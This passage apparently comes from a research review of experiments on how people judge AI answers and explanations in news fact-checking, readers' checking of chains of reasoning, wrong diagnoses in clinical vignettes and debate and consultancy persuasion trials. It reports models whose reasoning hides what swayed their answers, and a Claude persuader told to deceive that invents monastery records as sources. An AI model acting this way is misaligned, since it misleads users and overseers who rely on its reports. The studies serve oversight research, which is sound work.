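The second result is surprising because an honest "I don't know" should be harmless. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often began with "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as mild support. Readers might also have noticed that ChatGPT usually called false headlines false, and inferred that a headline it was unsure about was more likely to be true. That inference would usually have been right, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. However, belief in those 13 didn't rise significantly, and a result based on two headlines may not apply to others.

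Uncertain labels do seem to affect belief in other settings. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people rated the accuracy of headlines that ChatGPT had supposedly labelled accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate, and their ratings fell in that order. People apparently treat "unverified" as a verdict between true and false.

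In DeVerna and colleagues' study, fact checks written by a person widened the gap by 18 points. Participants weren't told who had written these checks, so the result doesn't show that people trust humans more than AI. The human checks were always right, gave a clear verdict and described the publisher's reputation.

### Whether people catch rarer errors

Models now make fewer factual errors than GPT-3.5 did, but people might also be less likely to catch the remaining ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how an adviser's record affects people's response to its next mistake. In the third experiment, 420 students answered science and logic questions, then got advice from an AI on five of them. Some talked with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, while others saw only a one-line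 hint.

The AI answered all of the first four questions correctly for some students and all four incorrectly for others. It always gave the wrong answer to the fifth, which was the question that the student had been most confident about and had answered correctly. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question, so they could tell how reliable the AI was.

| Students who switched to the wrong answer | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
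|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, no feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **Hint, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **Hint, no feedback** | 19% | 16% |

People were much more likely to accept the AI's next error if feedback had shown them that it had a good record. Without feedback, its past accuracy made no significant difference. Conversations also persuaded students more than hints did, even though students had been about 95% sure of their original answer.

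The comparison was extreme, since no one would use an AI that is always wrong, and the AI was defending its errors on purpose. An improvement from 80% to 95% accuracy would probably change people's behaviour much less, and people who can't check the answers may never notice it.

Rarity can make errors harder to catch for another reason. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of the studies, they missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the items. They weren't looking for AI errors, but an evaluator who has got used to right answers could miss wrong ones in the same way.

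Even if this happens, a more accurate model can leave people with fewer errors overall. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, and its users trust it so much more that they accept 80% of its errors instead of 40%. They would then accept 4 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 8. However, they would be less likely to catch any given error, which matters most when one accepted mistake can do serious harm.

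## Experiments in which people read a model's chain of reasoning

Many AI systems now show users some of the chain of reasoning that the model produces before it answers. This reasoning is meant to help the model find the answer, whereas in most of the fact-checking experiments the model wrote its explanation to support a verdict. The reasoning often includes calculations, doubts and false starts. A reader might notice where it goes wrong, or might trust the answer more because so much work seems to have gone into it.

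### Why the text may not report the cause

A chain of reasoning, unlike an explanation written afterwards, can influence the answer. But it may still leave out something that influenced the answer more.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added cues to multiple-choice exam questions and looked at cases where the cue swayed the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. In the other 41%, someone reading R1's reasoning would not have learned that the cue had affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support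 it with different reasoning each time, so at least one of the chains supports a wrong answer.

Users often don't see the model's original chain of reasoning. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show what appears to be a summary.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain influenced later ones. They used chains that two models had written for 15 school arithmetic problems. To test a sentence's influence, they deleted it, kept the rest of the text and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one.

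Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, picking the one influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions.

One problem was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started planning what to find first. Deleting a more obvious candidate, the sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, made no difference, probably because the figure was still in the problem itself.

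The deletion test therefore measures what affects the next thing a model writes, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Both models solved all 15 problems. The result is a problem for people who read chains to learn how a model works, but it matters less to an evaluator, who can check a calculation without knowing which sentence led to it.

### A chain with one false step

Suppose a shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then takes 25% off in a sale. Someone asks a model for the sale price, and it reasons as follows:

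1. The coat starts at £80, and 25% of £80 is £20.
2. The price goes up by £20, to £100.
3. The sale takes off the same 25%, which is £20.
4. £100 − £20 = £80, so the coat costs £80 in the sale.

Step 3 is false. The sale takes 25% off £100, and 25% of £100 is £25, so the coat costs £75. But the step seems plausible because the reader has just seen 25% come to £20, and step 4 subtracts correctly. The answer also fits the common intuition that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out.

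A chain of reasoning can reach a wrong conclusion even when each step sounds plausible, because the conclusion depends on every step. If a chain has seven steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is only about 70%. However, a chain with a false step can still reach the right answer by luck.

A reader who checks the chain step by step recalculates each number and asks what it is based on. At step 3, the reader would ask "25% of what?" and find the error. But this check can miss information that the chain leaves out. Suppose the buyer also has a £5 voucher, and the chain gets step 3 right but omits the voucher. Every step is then true, but the answer of £75 is still wrong. To catch this, the reader has to return to the question and look for anything the chain didn't use. The explanation in the disease test similarly leaves out how rare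 the disease is.

### How often people find the flaw

Missing steps are also harder to notice in practice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one chain in which a model judged whether the behaviour in an illustrated scene was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound, and the researchers had planted an error in the others. People reported an error in 69% of chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 16% of the sound chains, so some of these reports were probably false alarms. Reasoning text can also sway model judges, and missing steps were the hardest error for them to detect as well.

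People who missed an error agreed with the model's verdict almost as much as people who had read a sound chain (4.1 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale), while people who noticed an error agreed less (3.3). Confident wording also made people less likely to report errors (41%, compared with 50% for cautious wording). These averages appear to include the sound chains, so confident wording may have discouraged people from reporting errors whether or not the chain contained one.

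In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students had to find the faulty step in a solution. Each student checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, nine of which contained a planted error. Students who read ordinary text judged 74% of the solutions correctly, and students who saw the steps as a connected diagram judged 86% correctly. Someone who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so these figures are weak evidence of how well students could tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

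The share of errors that students located is better evidence, because each solution had four to seven steps and a guess would rarely pick the step with the error. Students located 66% of errors with ordinary text and 85% with the diagram. The layout probably made checking easier, as the drawn paths did in the maze experiments. But the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the significance tests need checking.

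Another attempt to make chains easier to check did not clearly help people judge answers. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model include in each step everything a reader needed to verify it, which made the text about three times as long. Eighty people judged four arithmetic solutions each, two of them wrong. The 37 who read the self-contained steps rated them more useful and easier to use than the other 43 rated ordinary chains, but they judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the other group. Thirteen of the 37 caught at least one of their two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43. Both differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

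### Acceptance with the reasoning on display

Palod and colleagues' experiment with one-sided and two-sided arguments on difficult exam problems also had groups that saw DeepSeek-R1's full chain of reasoning or a summary of up to 250 words.

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| **Summary of the reasoning** | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
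| **Full reasoning** | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |

The acceptance rates follow from the paper's accuracy figures, and a second breakdown differs by a point or two. The data only weakly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that full reasoning persuades people without informing them. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw it were as accurate as people who saw arguments for both sides. With such small groups, though, differences of 10 points could easily be chance.

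Participants accepted wrong answers far more often when they found the model's reasoning helpful. After each judgment, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they said yes, they had accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they said no, they had accepted about 53% and 22%. Confusing reasoning may therefore have alerted them to errors, while clear reasoning may have led them to accept most answers, right or wrong. But they rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

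Participants also said that the one-sided argument helped them understand R1's reasoning more often (83% of the time) than the chain did (57%). A different model had written that argument afterwards, so it couldn't have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

Reading a model's reasoning helps people less when they can check the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems, some with the model's justification and some without. They were right 81% of the time with it and 84% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

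How a chain looks can also affect whether people accept the answer. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to an arithmetic or reading question. Some saw ordinary chains, and others saw chains with the key facts highlighted.

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary chain** | 79% | 28% | 62 seconds |
| **Highlighted chain** | 84% | 45% | 47 seconds |

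The highlights saved time, but students who saw them accepted many more wrong answers. Given these averages, highlights would improve overall accuracy only if the model was right more than about 75% of the time. No group saw the answer alone, so the experiment can't show whether the chains themselves helped.

A much larger experiment tested whether people defer to reasoning even when they have information the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted whether job candidates would be hired, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. In the second half, they also saw each candidate's score for personality fit, which they knew the AI didn't have.

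| | Agreed with the AI, first half | Agreed with the AI, second half |
|---|---|---|
| **No reasoning** | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| **Brief reasoning** | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| **Long reasoning** | 90.7% | 81.7% |

People relied on the AI less once they had the extra information, but seeing reasoning made this drop smaller. Long reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning. The reliance rates combine right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show how many more errors people accepted. The accuracy figures suggest that deferring to the AI made people less accurate. The extra information raised accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning and 15.0 points for people who saw long reasoning. Part of that gap may be because reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first half, which left less room to improve.

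### How often users question reasoning in practice

Participants in these experiments have to judge every answer, while people who use an AI assistant in daily life may not stop to do so. Conversation logs could show how often these users question the reasoning they see, but there is little evidence on this.

The closest figures come from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which tracks 11 behaviours in conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. The Decoder reports that one of these, questioning Claude's reasoning, was 3.1 percentage points less common when Claude produced something like a document or code. This doesn't prove that polished work makes people careless, since people can test code by running it.

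According to an online summary of *The AI Fluency Index*, people who followed up on an answer questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often as people who didn't. This is partly true by definition, because nobody can question an answer without sending another message. The measure may also count people who question the reasons in Claude's final answer, not only the chain of reasoning shown before it.

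Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of AI answers and user replies for signs that the user accepted, checked or challenged the answer. They found that scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations. 32% of the relevant answers referred to a source of information, but only 1.3% included a web address the user could follow. The study covers answers in general, so it doesn't show how people respond to displayed reasoning.

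Logs can show how often users express doubt and in what kinds of conversation, but measuring how often they accept wrong answers also requires finding out which answers were wrong. A user who doesn't object may have believed the answer, ignored it or checked it elsewhere. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people say they use these systems, one participant said they verified information themselves when it was for a university essay. Another checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear", which offers little protection when a wrong answer comes with plausible reasoning.

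## Clinical experiments with incorrect, explained AI diagnoses

People who check only the answers that seem wrong must know enough to notice a wrong one. Doctors should be good at this, since they have years of training and can often form their own view of a case. Researchers test them with vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient with some test results and perhaps an X-ray. The researchers know the correct diagnosis and add AI advice to each case, making some of it wrong on purpose, which no hospital could do with real patients. They can also control for a case's difficulty by giving some doctors correct advice about it and others incorrect advice.

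Few clinical experiments measure doctors' accuracy both without AI and with unexplained AI advice, so most can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the effect of explaining it.

### Biased models and heatmaps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured both in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed real cases of acute respiratory failure and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

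The clinicians judged two cases alone and then six with an AI model's ratings. Three of the six ratings came from a standard model and three from a biased one, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

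Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, as reported by The Hospitalist:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased advice caused nearly all the harm. Heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that Healthcare Dive describes as nonsignificant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly rule out, so the biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that the patients didn't have.

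Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the flaws in the heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them. In the image-classification experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people did lose trust in a system whose explanations made little sense. A heatmap on an X-ray may be harder to interpret. Someone who sees a coloured patch over a bone has to realise that the model ignored the lungs and its rating is therefore worthless. The clinicians also weren't radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better.

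These heatmaps were meant to look wrong, so the experiment tested whether a bad explanation helps people recognize bad advice, not whether a plausible explanation makes bad advice more convincing.

### Written explanations, heatmaps and examples

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they described the location and size of a finding as a radiologist would.

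When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. But accuracy over all the images didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a gain of about 3 points on its correct suggestions is enough to offset a 7.3-point loss on its errors. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Written explanations seem to have made participants more willing to accept the AI's suggestions in general, rather than better at telling which were right.

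Most of the evidence that written explanations cause overreliance comes from comparing them with other explanations. Comparing them with the AI's suggestion alone is a stronger test, and Kayser and colleagues report one such comparison. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, regardless of whether the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong but its written explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

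An explanation can accurately describe a shadow on the lung and still be wrong about its cause. Doctors who check that description against the X-ray will find nothing wrong. In one of the experiment's cases, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, and the radiologists rated its explanation highly. Similarly, the model in the disease test supported a wrong answer with a true statement about the 5% error rate.

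Heatmaps and text together worked best when right suggestions had mostly correct explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with the suggestion alone. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the quality of the suggestion, explanations tended to make participants less accurate. A doctor can't know in advance which kind of case they have, so the benefit depends on how often the model's explanations get worse when its answers do.

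Participants couldn't tell which format helped them. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, below having no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the same model produced all the suggestions.

Another chest X-ray experiment, with 220 US doctors, compared two kinds of visual explanation. Some doctors saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's. The AI was wrong in two of the eight cases.

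| | Doctor right when AI was right | Doctor right when AI was wrong | Time spent on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box** | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19 seconds |
| **Typical X-ray** | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23 seconds |

Boxes helped doctors accept correct advice. The small difference on wrong advice could be due to chance, but the experiment included only 429 judgments of wrong advice, so it could also have missed a real effect. Doctors who saw boxes did agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. All the advice came with an explanation, so we can't tell from the results whether either kind of explanation was more misleading than no explanation.

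The researchers randomly varied whether the advice on each case was correct, so the results show how much incorrect advice affected doctors' accuracy. Across both groups, doctors were right 89% of the time with correct advice and 25% of the time with incorrect advice. When the AI agreed, 92% of doctors correctly called one X-ray normal, but only 17 of 56 (30%) did when the AI suggested pneumonia.

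The clearest evidence that explanations raise acceptance of wrong medical advice comes from written explanations without visuals. Visual explanations have produced better results, although their benefits are inconsistent. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without a lesion) was 83.8% with an explained AI and 79.1% with an unexplained one. Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms.

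A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans unaided, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

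### Specialists and other doctors

Doctors who specialise in a task can be expected to depend less on advice and its explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Each doctor reviewed eight cases with a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, arrows pointed to the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis.

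Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-specialists benefit more, but one significant and one nonsignificant result don't establish that. The two effects are only about 2 points apart, and the researchers didn't test in their regression whether the effect of arrows differed between the groups. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since many of the cases were easy for them.

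All of the advice in this experiment was correct, so doctors were right whenever they agreed with it, and the researchers in effect measured the correct acceptance rate. The arrows might have raised acceptance of wrong diagnoses just as much. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because, with so few cases, doctors who noticed an error might have dismissed the adviser as incompetent. They believe their participants would have followed wrong advice too, because doctors in an earlier experiment with the same materials often did.

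Experience seems to protect somewhat against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The supposed AI's suggestions were all correct on the first 10, to establish its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
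|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate to begin with. The very experienced radiologists rejected more of the wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell by almost half. Accuracy under normal conditions therefore did not reliably predict how well a radiologist would reject wrong suggestions.

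### Advice from language models

The imaging systems in these experiments gave brief advice about an image. A language model can discuss a patient's whole history and give a long argument for a diagnosis, and doctors can choose whether to consult it.

In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors used AI diagnostic advice that sometimes contained errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according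 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Other doctors, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored the possible diagnoses listed in each answer, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| **Correct first-choice diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

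These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the second group's cases had no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the unadjusted gap of about 14 points in first-choice diagnoses means a gap of about 29 points on the cases with errors.

Training in AI didn't make the doctors immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also lacked a group that worked without AI and a group that saw a wrong diagnosis without supporting reasons, so it can't show how much the model's reasons contributed.

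Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different kinds of explanation. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with reasons for each, or a diagnosis with a chain of reasoning. The incorrect diagnoses were GPT-4's own mistakes rather than errors inserted by the researchers.

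Radiologists who saw the chain of reasoning did best. They were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors. But the share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted doesn't support this:

| | Model's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses accepted, explanation also wrong |
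|---|---|---|
| **Plain diagnosis** | 75% | 30.6% |
| **List of five** | 65% (first choice) | 80.0% |
| **Chain of reasoning** | 80% | 30.4% |

The group with the chain of reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as the group with the plain diagnosis. The chain-of-reasoning group also received better advice, because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it wrote out its reasoning. The chain of reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers looked only at cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which the format made the most difference.

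When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the radiologists mostly accepted it, even though the right diagnosis appeared lower on the list in three of the seven cases. This result is more surprising because doctors often write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon, so the alternatives should have made the radiologists more willing to reject the first one. However, each format had only four to seven cases with wrong advice, and the cases sometimes differed between formats, so some of the wrong diagnoses on the lists may have been harder to reject.

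*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. For each patient, the doctors gave one diagnosis on their own, a second after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after reading the model's analysis and chain of reasoning.

The model helped less experienced doctors but gave specialists no significant benefit. When its suggestions left out the right disease, doctors often failed to improve or did worse, and reading the model's reasoning didn't undo the harm. With seven doctors at each level of experience, the experiment was too small to show how often this happens, but it suggests that showing doctors the reasoning behind a wrong answer is a poor way to correct them once they have moved towards it.

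### From vignettes to patients

In most of these experiments, doctors saw far more errors than they would probably tolerate in a system they used every day:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong or biased |
|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps | 50% from biased models |
| Kayser and colleagues, text and heatmaps | 30% |
| Boxes and typical X-rays | 25% |
| Gaube and colleagues, arrows | 0% |
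| Qazi and colleagues, language model advice | 50% of cases in one group |
| Spitzer and colleagues, language model formats | 20–35% |

In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians shown heatmaps gained 4.4 points of accuracy from the standard model and lost 9.1 from the biased one. If each model supplied half the advice, as in the experiment, accuracy would fall by about 2 points. The AI would improve overall accuracy if less than about a third of the advice were biased (4.4 / 13.5), or less than about a fifth without heatmaps. These limits are rough, and even if average accuracy rose slightly, the biased model could keep making the same mistake on patients over 80.

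This calculation also assumes that doctors would treat a better system's errors the same way. They might check its advice less, like the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment who had seen the AI answer four questions correctly. But doctors who used one system for months might learn where it fails. An experiment that lasts an hour or so can't settle this. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures to practice, because their AI was simulated.

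Participants also knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how much doctors relied on the advice. The direction isn't obvious, because doctors responsible for a real patient have a reason to check the advice but less time to do so on a busy ward. Kayser and colleagues tried to make the task matter by doubling the pay of the most accurate fifth of participants, but this is a weak substitute for having a patient's health at stake.

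Vignettes also limit what doctors can find out. The written descriptions in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment averaged 55 words. In a hospital, a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can examine the patient again, look up an old scan, order a test or wait a day. Any of these could expose a wrong diagnosis that a participant in an experiment would have to accept or reject immediately. But the wrong diagnosis could also lead the doctor to order the wrong test and miss the error.

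None of these experiments took place during patient care. Gaube and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few studies had tested imaging AI in ordinary clinical settings, and that the results were inconclusive. Even a study that found better outcomes with AI wouldn't show what the explanations contributed. A hospital could test this by showing doctors the AI's explanations for a random half of patients, recording whether the doctors accepted its advice, and later establishing which diagnoses were right.

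Such a trial would have to be large, because a good system makes few errors. If an AI is wrong for 5% of patients, 1,000 patients would yield about 50 errors, 25 with explanations and 25 without. If doctors accept around half of the errors, the acceptance rates of the two groups would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. The trial would need about 16,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

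## Persuasion experiments that assign the model a wrong answer

In most of the clinical experiments, researchers planted wrong advice. In persuasion experiments, they also have a model defend the wrong answer, often in a live conversation. They choose the answer and tell the model to convince the evaluator that it is right, and nobody argues the other side. This lets researchers get as many wrong answers as they need, on any question. But a model told to mislead may be more or less persuasive than one that gives a wrong answer by mistake.

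### Consultancy

The standard version of this design is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared with debate. A judge sees two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. A single adviser, the consultant, must defend one of them, chosen at random. The judge and the consultant take turns writing messages until the judge is ready to pick an answer.

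Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, or training on human approval. The worst case is that evaluators can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Training then gives the model no reason to prefer right answers, so between two options it might be right only half the time. Consultancy reproduces this by forcing the consultant to defend the wrong answer in exactly half the sessions. The accuracy formula becomes

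accuracy = 50% + ½ × (correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

When a consultant argues for the wrong one of two answers half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%, as does a judge who never believes it. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people were right 51% of the time before talking to the consultant and 49% afterwards.

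Researchers have varied this design. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained the consultant to be persuasive and didn't let the judge ask questions. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting the model choose which answer to defend, while training it to be as convincing as possible. Any wrong answer it defends is then one it picked itself, which makes it more like a natural error.

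### Claude and paid persuaders in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared a model with human persuaders who had money at stake. They gave 888 Americans a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some questions were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

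Every participant earned £5. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders got another £10, and so did the most accurate quiz takers. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice "may or may not be helpful". Claude's instructions told it to pretend that it was always steering people towards the truth. For the factual questions, it also received the correct answer.

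| | Accuracy when the persuader defended the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader defended the wrong answer | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0 |
| **Human persuader** | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| **Claude** | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the group averages. They count a choice as an acceptance if it matches the answer the persuader defended. For people working alone, they use the answer the persuader would have defended. By these estimates, Claude made people much more willing to accept whatever it defended but didn't change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over both kinds of question, people were right about 69% of the time with Claude and 70% alone, but their average confidence was 79% with Claude and 67% alone.

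The harm depends on how often the adviser is wrong. A truthful Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and a deceptive one lowered it by 15.1. An adviser with the same effects would therefore raise accuracy overall if it defended the right answer more than about 55% of the time.

Asking for evidence didn't necessarily expose the deception. One quiz taker had to judge whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude claimed that it was, and that Martin had been added later. When the quiz taker asked for sources, Claude cited monastery records that listed him as "Brother Luther".

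The human persuaders were a weaker benchmark than readers might expect given their bonuses. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, and one recommended New Zealand as an answer because it "sounds better". Liu and colleagues looked for features of Claude's writing that might explain its advantage. When they tested five together, only its use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" remained significant. The analysis was exploratory, and such words may just be correlated with something else that persuades people.

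A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 had a similar result. People answered correctly 75.3% of the time on their own, 83.6% when the model defended the right answer, and 57.8% when it defended the wrong one. These averages imply that d' fell slightly, from about 1.4 to 1.2.

Neither experiment had a group that saw the persuader's answer without any argument. The results therefore show how much a persuader can sway people, but not how much of that effect came from its arguments.

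### Wrong labels with and without an explanation

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compares AI feedback with and without an explanation. Its 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's feedback, and could then change their rating. About half of the participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and the others saw the label with an explanation. Half the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true headline false or a false one true.

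An earlier version of the team's paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), describes how they made the explanations. They had GPT-3 complete sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". A program ranked the completions, and the researchers checked them and discarded the unsuitable ones. They wanted to test deceptive explanations at their best, so the effect may be larger than unfiltered text would produce.

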